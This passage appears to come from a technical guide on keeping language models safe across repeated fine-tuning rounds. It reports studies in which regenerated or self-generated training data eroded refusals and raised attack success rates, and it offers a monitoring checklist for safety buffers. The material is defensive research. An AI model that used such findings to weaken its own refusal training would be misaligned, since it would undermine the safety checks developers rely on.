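Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that the cue slightly shifts the first few tokens of an answer, and that repetition amplifies the shift. The models did differ most from the original at those tokens. At first, adding "Excellent" to a request left the models about as safe as before or made them refuse more, so checking the first buffer would not have revealed a problem. Scores on school maths and instruction following did not fall either.

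Unlike ordinary replay, the experiment had no separate fine-tuning task and used only 20 training requests. Its published figures come from the pass with the highest harm scores among models that still wrote coherent text. The results also depended on the cue, and "Do not help with my request" lowered compliance or left it about the same. GR-SAP's correction step uses a similar instruction to refuse, so it may be safer than a neutral cue. A developer who regenerates examples with extra text in the prompt should still test the effect over several rounds.

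Mixing in ordinary harmless requests did not reliably help. With 5 harmful and 15 harmless requests, Qwen3's compliance rose to 71.7% when the model with the cue wrote the answers. It fell to 14.0% when the model without the cue wrote them, but Phi-4's compliance rose to 74.9% in that same setting. Larger models also degraded more, which is a concern because most research on replay uses small models.

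In other experiments, models were trained on maths or coding problems that they had generated themselves, with no refusals in the data. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (Liu, Fu and Ho, 2026), three small models initially refused 96–99% of harmful requests, but only about 70–75% after 500 training steps. Most of the drop occurred in the first 200 steps. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) describes a steady rise in ASR over 20 rounds of self-training without outside correction.

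*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) examined the problems and solutions that one coding model had generated and found that harmful examples were unlikely to explain its loss of safety. These results look more like ordinary fine-tuning damage than the copying of a faulty buffer, and they show that replay is still needed when a model writes its own task data. As a remedy, Liu, Fu and Ho recorded the original model's activity in a small set of internal features linked to refusals, then penalised changes from it. Like a frozen buffer, this keeps the reference fixed at the original model.

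### When a frozen buffer goes out of date

A frozen buffer keeps training the model on the refusal policy that applied when the buffer was built. If a company decides that its medical assistant may now discuss safe drug doses, but the buffer still contains refusals of such questions, every new round of fine-tuning will teach the model to refuse them. A newly banned subject causes the opposite problem, because the buffer has no refusals for it and may contain helpful answers.

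New attacks can expose a similar gap. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested a fixed set of harmful requests, and their buffer contained only refusals of direct requests. Their low attack success rates do not show that the buffer would protect a model against new ways of disguising harmful requests.

SafeAnchor provides indirect evidence that safety information can become outdated. The method normally updates its map of safety-related weight directions after each domain. Without those updates, the final score fell from 85.2 to 80.1. Stored text is less likely to become outdated in this way, because changing the weights doesn't affect whether a stored response is a refusal.

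The safest way to update a buffer is to add to it instead of replacing it. The developer keeps the original examples that are still correct, removes those that conflict with the new policy, and adds checked examples for the new subjects or attacks. Training on saved logits would preserve any answers that the original model gave to newly banned requests, so those examples need supervised refusals. If all examples count equally, a larger buffer also gives replay more weight. With 5,000 task examples, expanding the buffer from 500 to 800 examples raises λ from 0.10 to 0.16.

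### Monitoring repeated rounds

1. Before the first round, save the original model, the buffer and any logits. Record ASR by category, over-refusal and general ability. Where possible, train separate LoRA corrections from the original model for different tasks, which avoids a chain of rounds altogether.

2. Set aside at least 200 harmful requests that never enter training. Add a second test set of recent attacks and real user requests, and refresh it regularly. If the refusal rate is about 95%, the margin of error with 200 requests is about three points.

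3. After each round, compare the results with the original model, not just with the previous round. A developer who accepts a 5% relative loss each time could approve ten rounds in a row while refusals fell to 60% of their original level.

4. Choose a limit for repair in advance. Guo and colleagues allowed a 5% relative loss, then trained for 200 steps on safety examples and the current task. Their check triggered three times in 15 rounds, and one repair was enough each time, raising the score from 86.2 to 88.9 on average. Training for 800 steps gained only another 0.3 points and cost more task performance. (They describe the check as a test of refusals but calculate its limit from the combined safety score, so the exact threshold is uncertain.) They did not measure over-refusal, which a developer should check after every repair.

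5. If the buffer uses generated examples, record which model wrote each one. Count the subjects and remove near-duplicates in every round. Keep the original examples in the mixture even when newer ones look better.

Some results call for more than another repair.

| Sign | Likely problem | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| ASR rises on recent attacks but not on the fixed test | The buffer lacks those attacks | Add checked refusals of them, with matching harmless requests |
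| ASR rises on the fixed test after every round | Replay is too weak, or regenerated examples have copied the damage | Rebuild the buffer from the original model and increase its weight |
| Loss on the buffer is near zero, but new harmful requests get answers | The model has memorised the buffer | Add more varied requests |
| Over-refusal rises from round to round | Refusals are spreading to harmless requests | Add harmless requests and reduce the weight of supervised refusals |
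| The policy changes | Some stored responses are now wrong | Correct them before the next round |
| The company adopts a new original model | Saved logits and self-written responses describe the old one | Measure the new model, then regenerate and check both |
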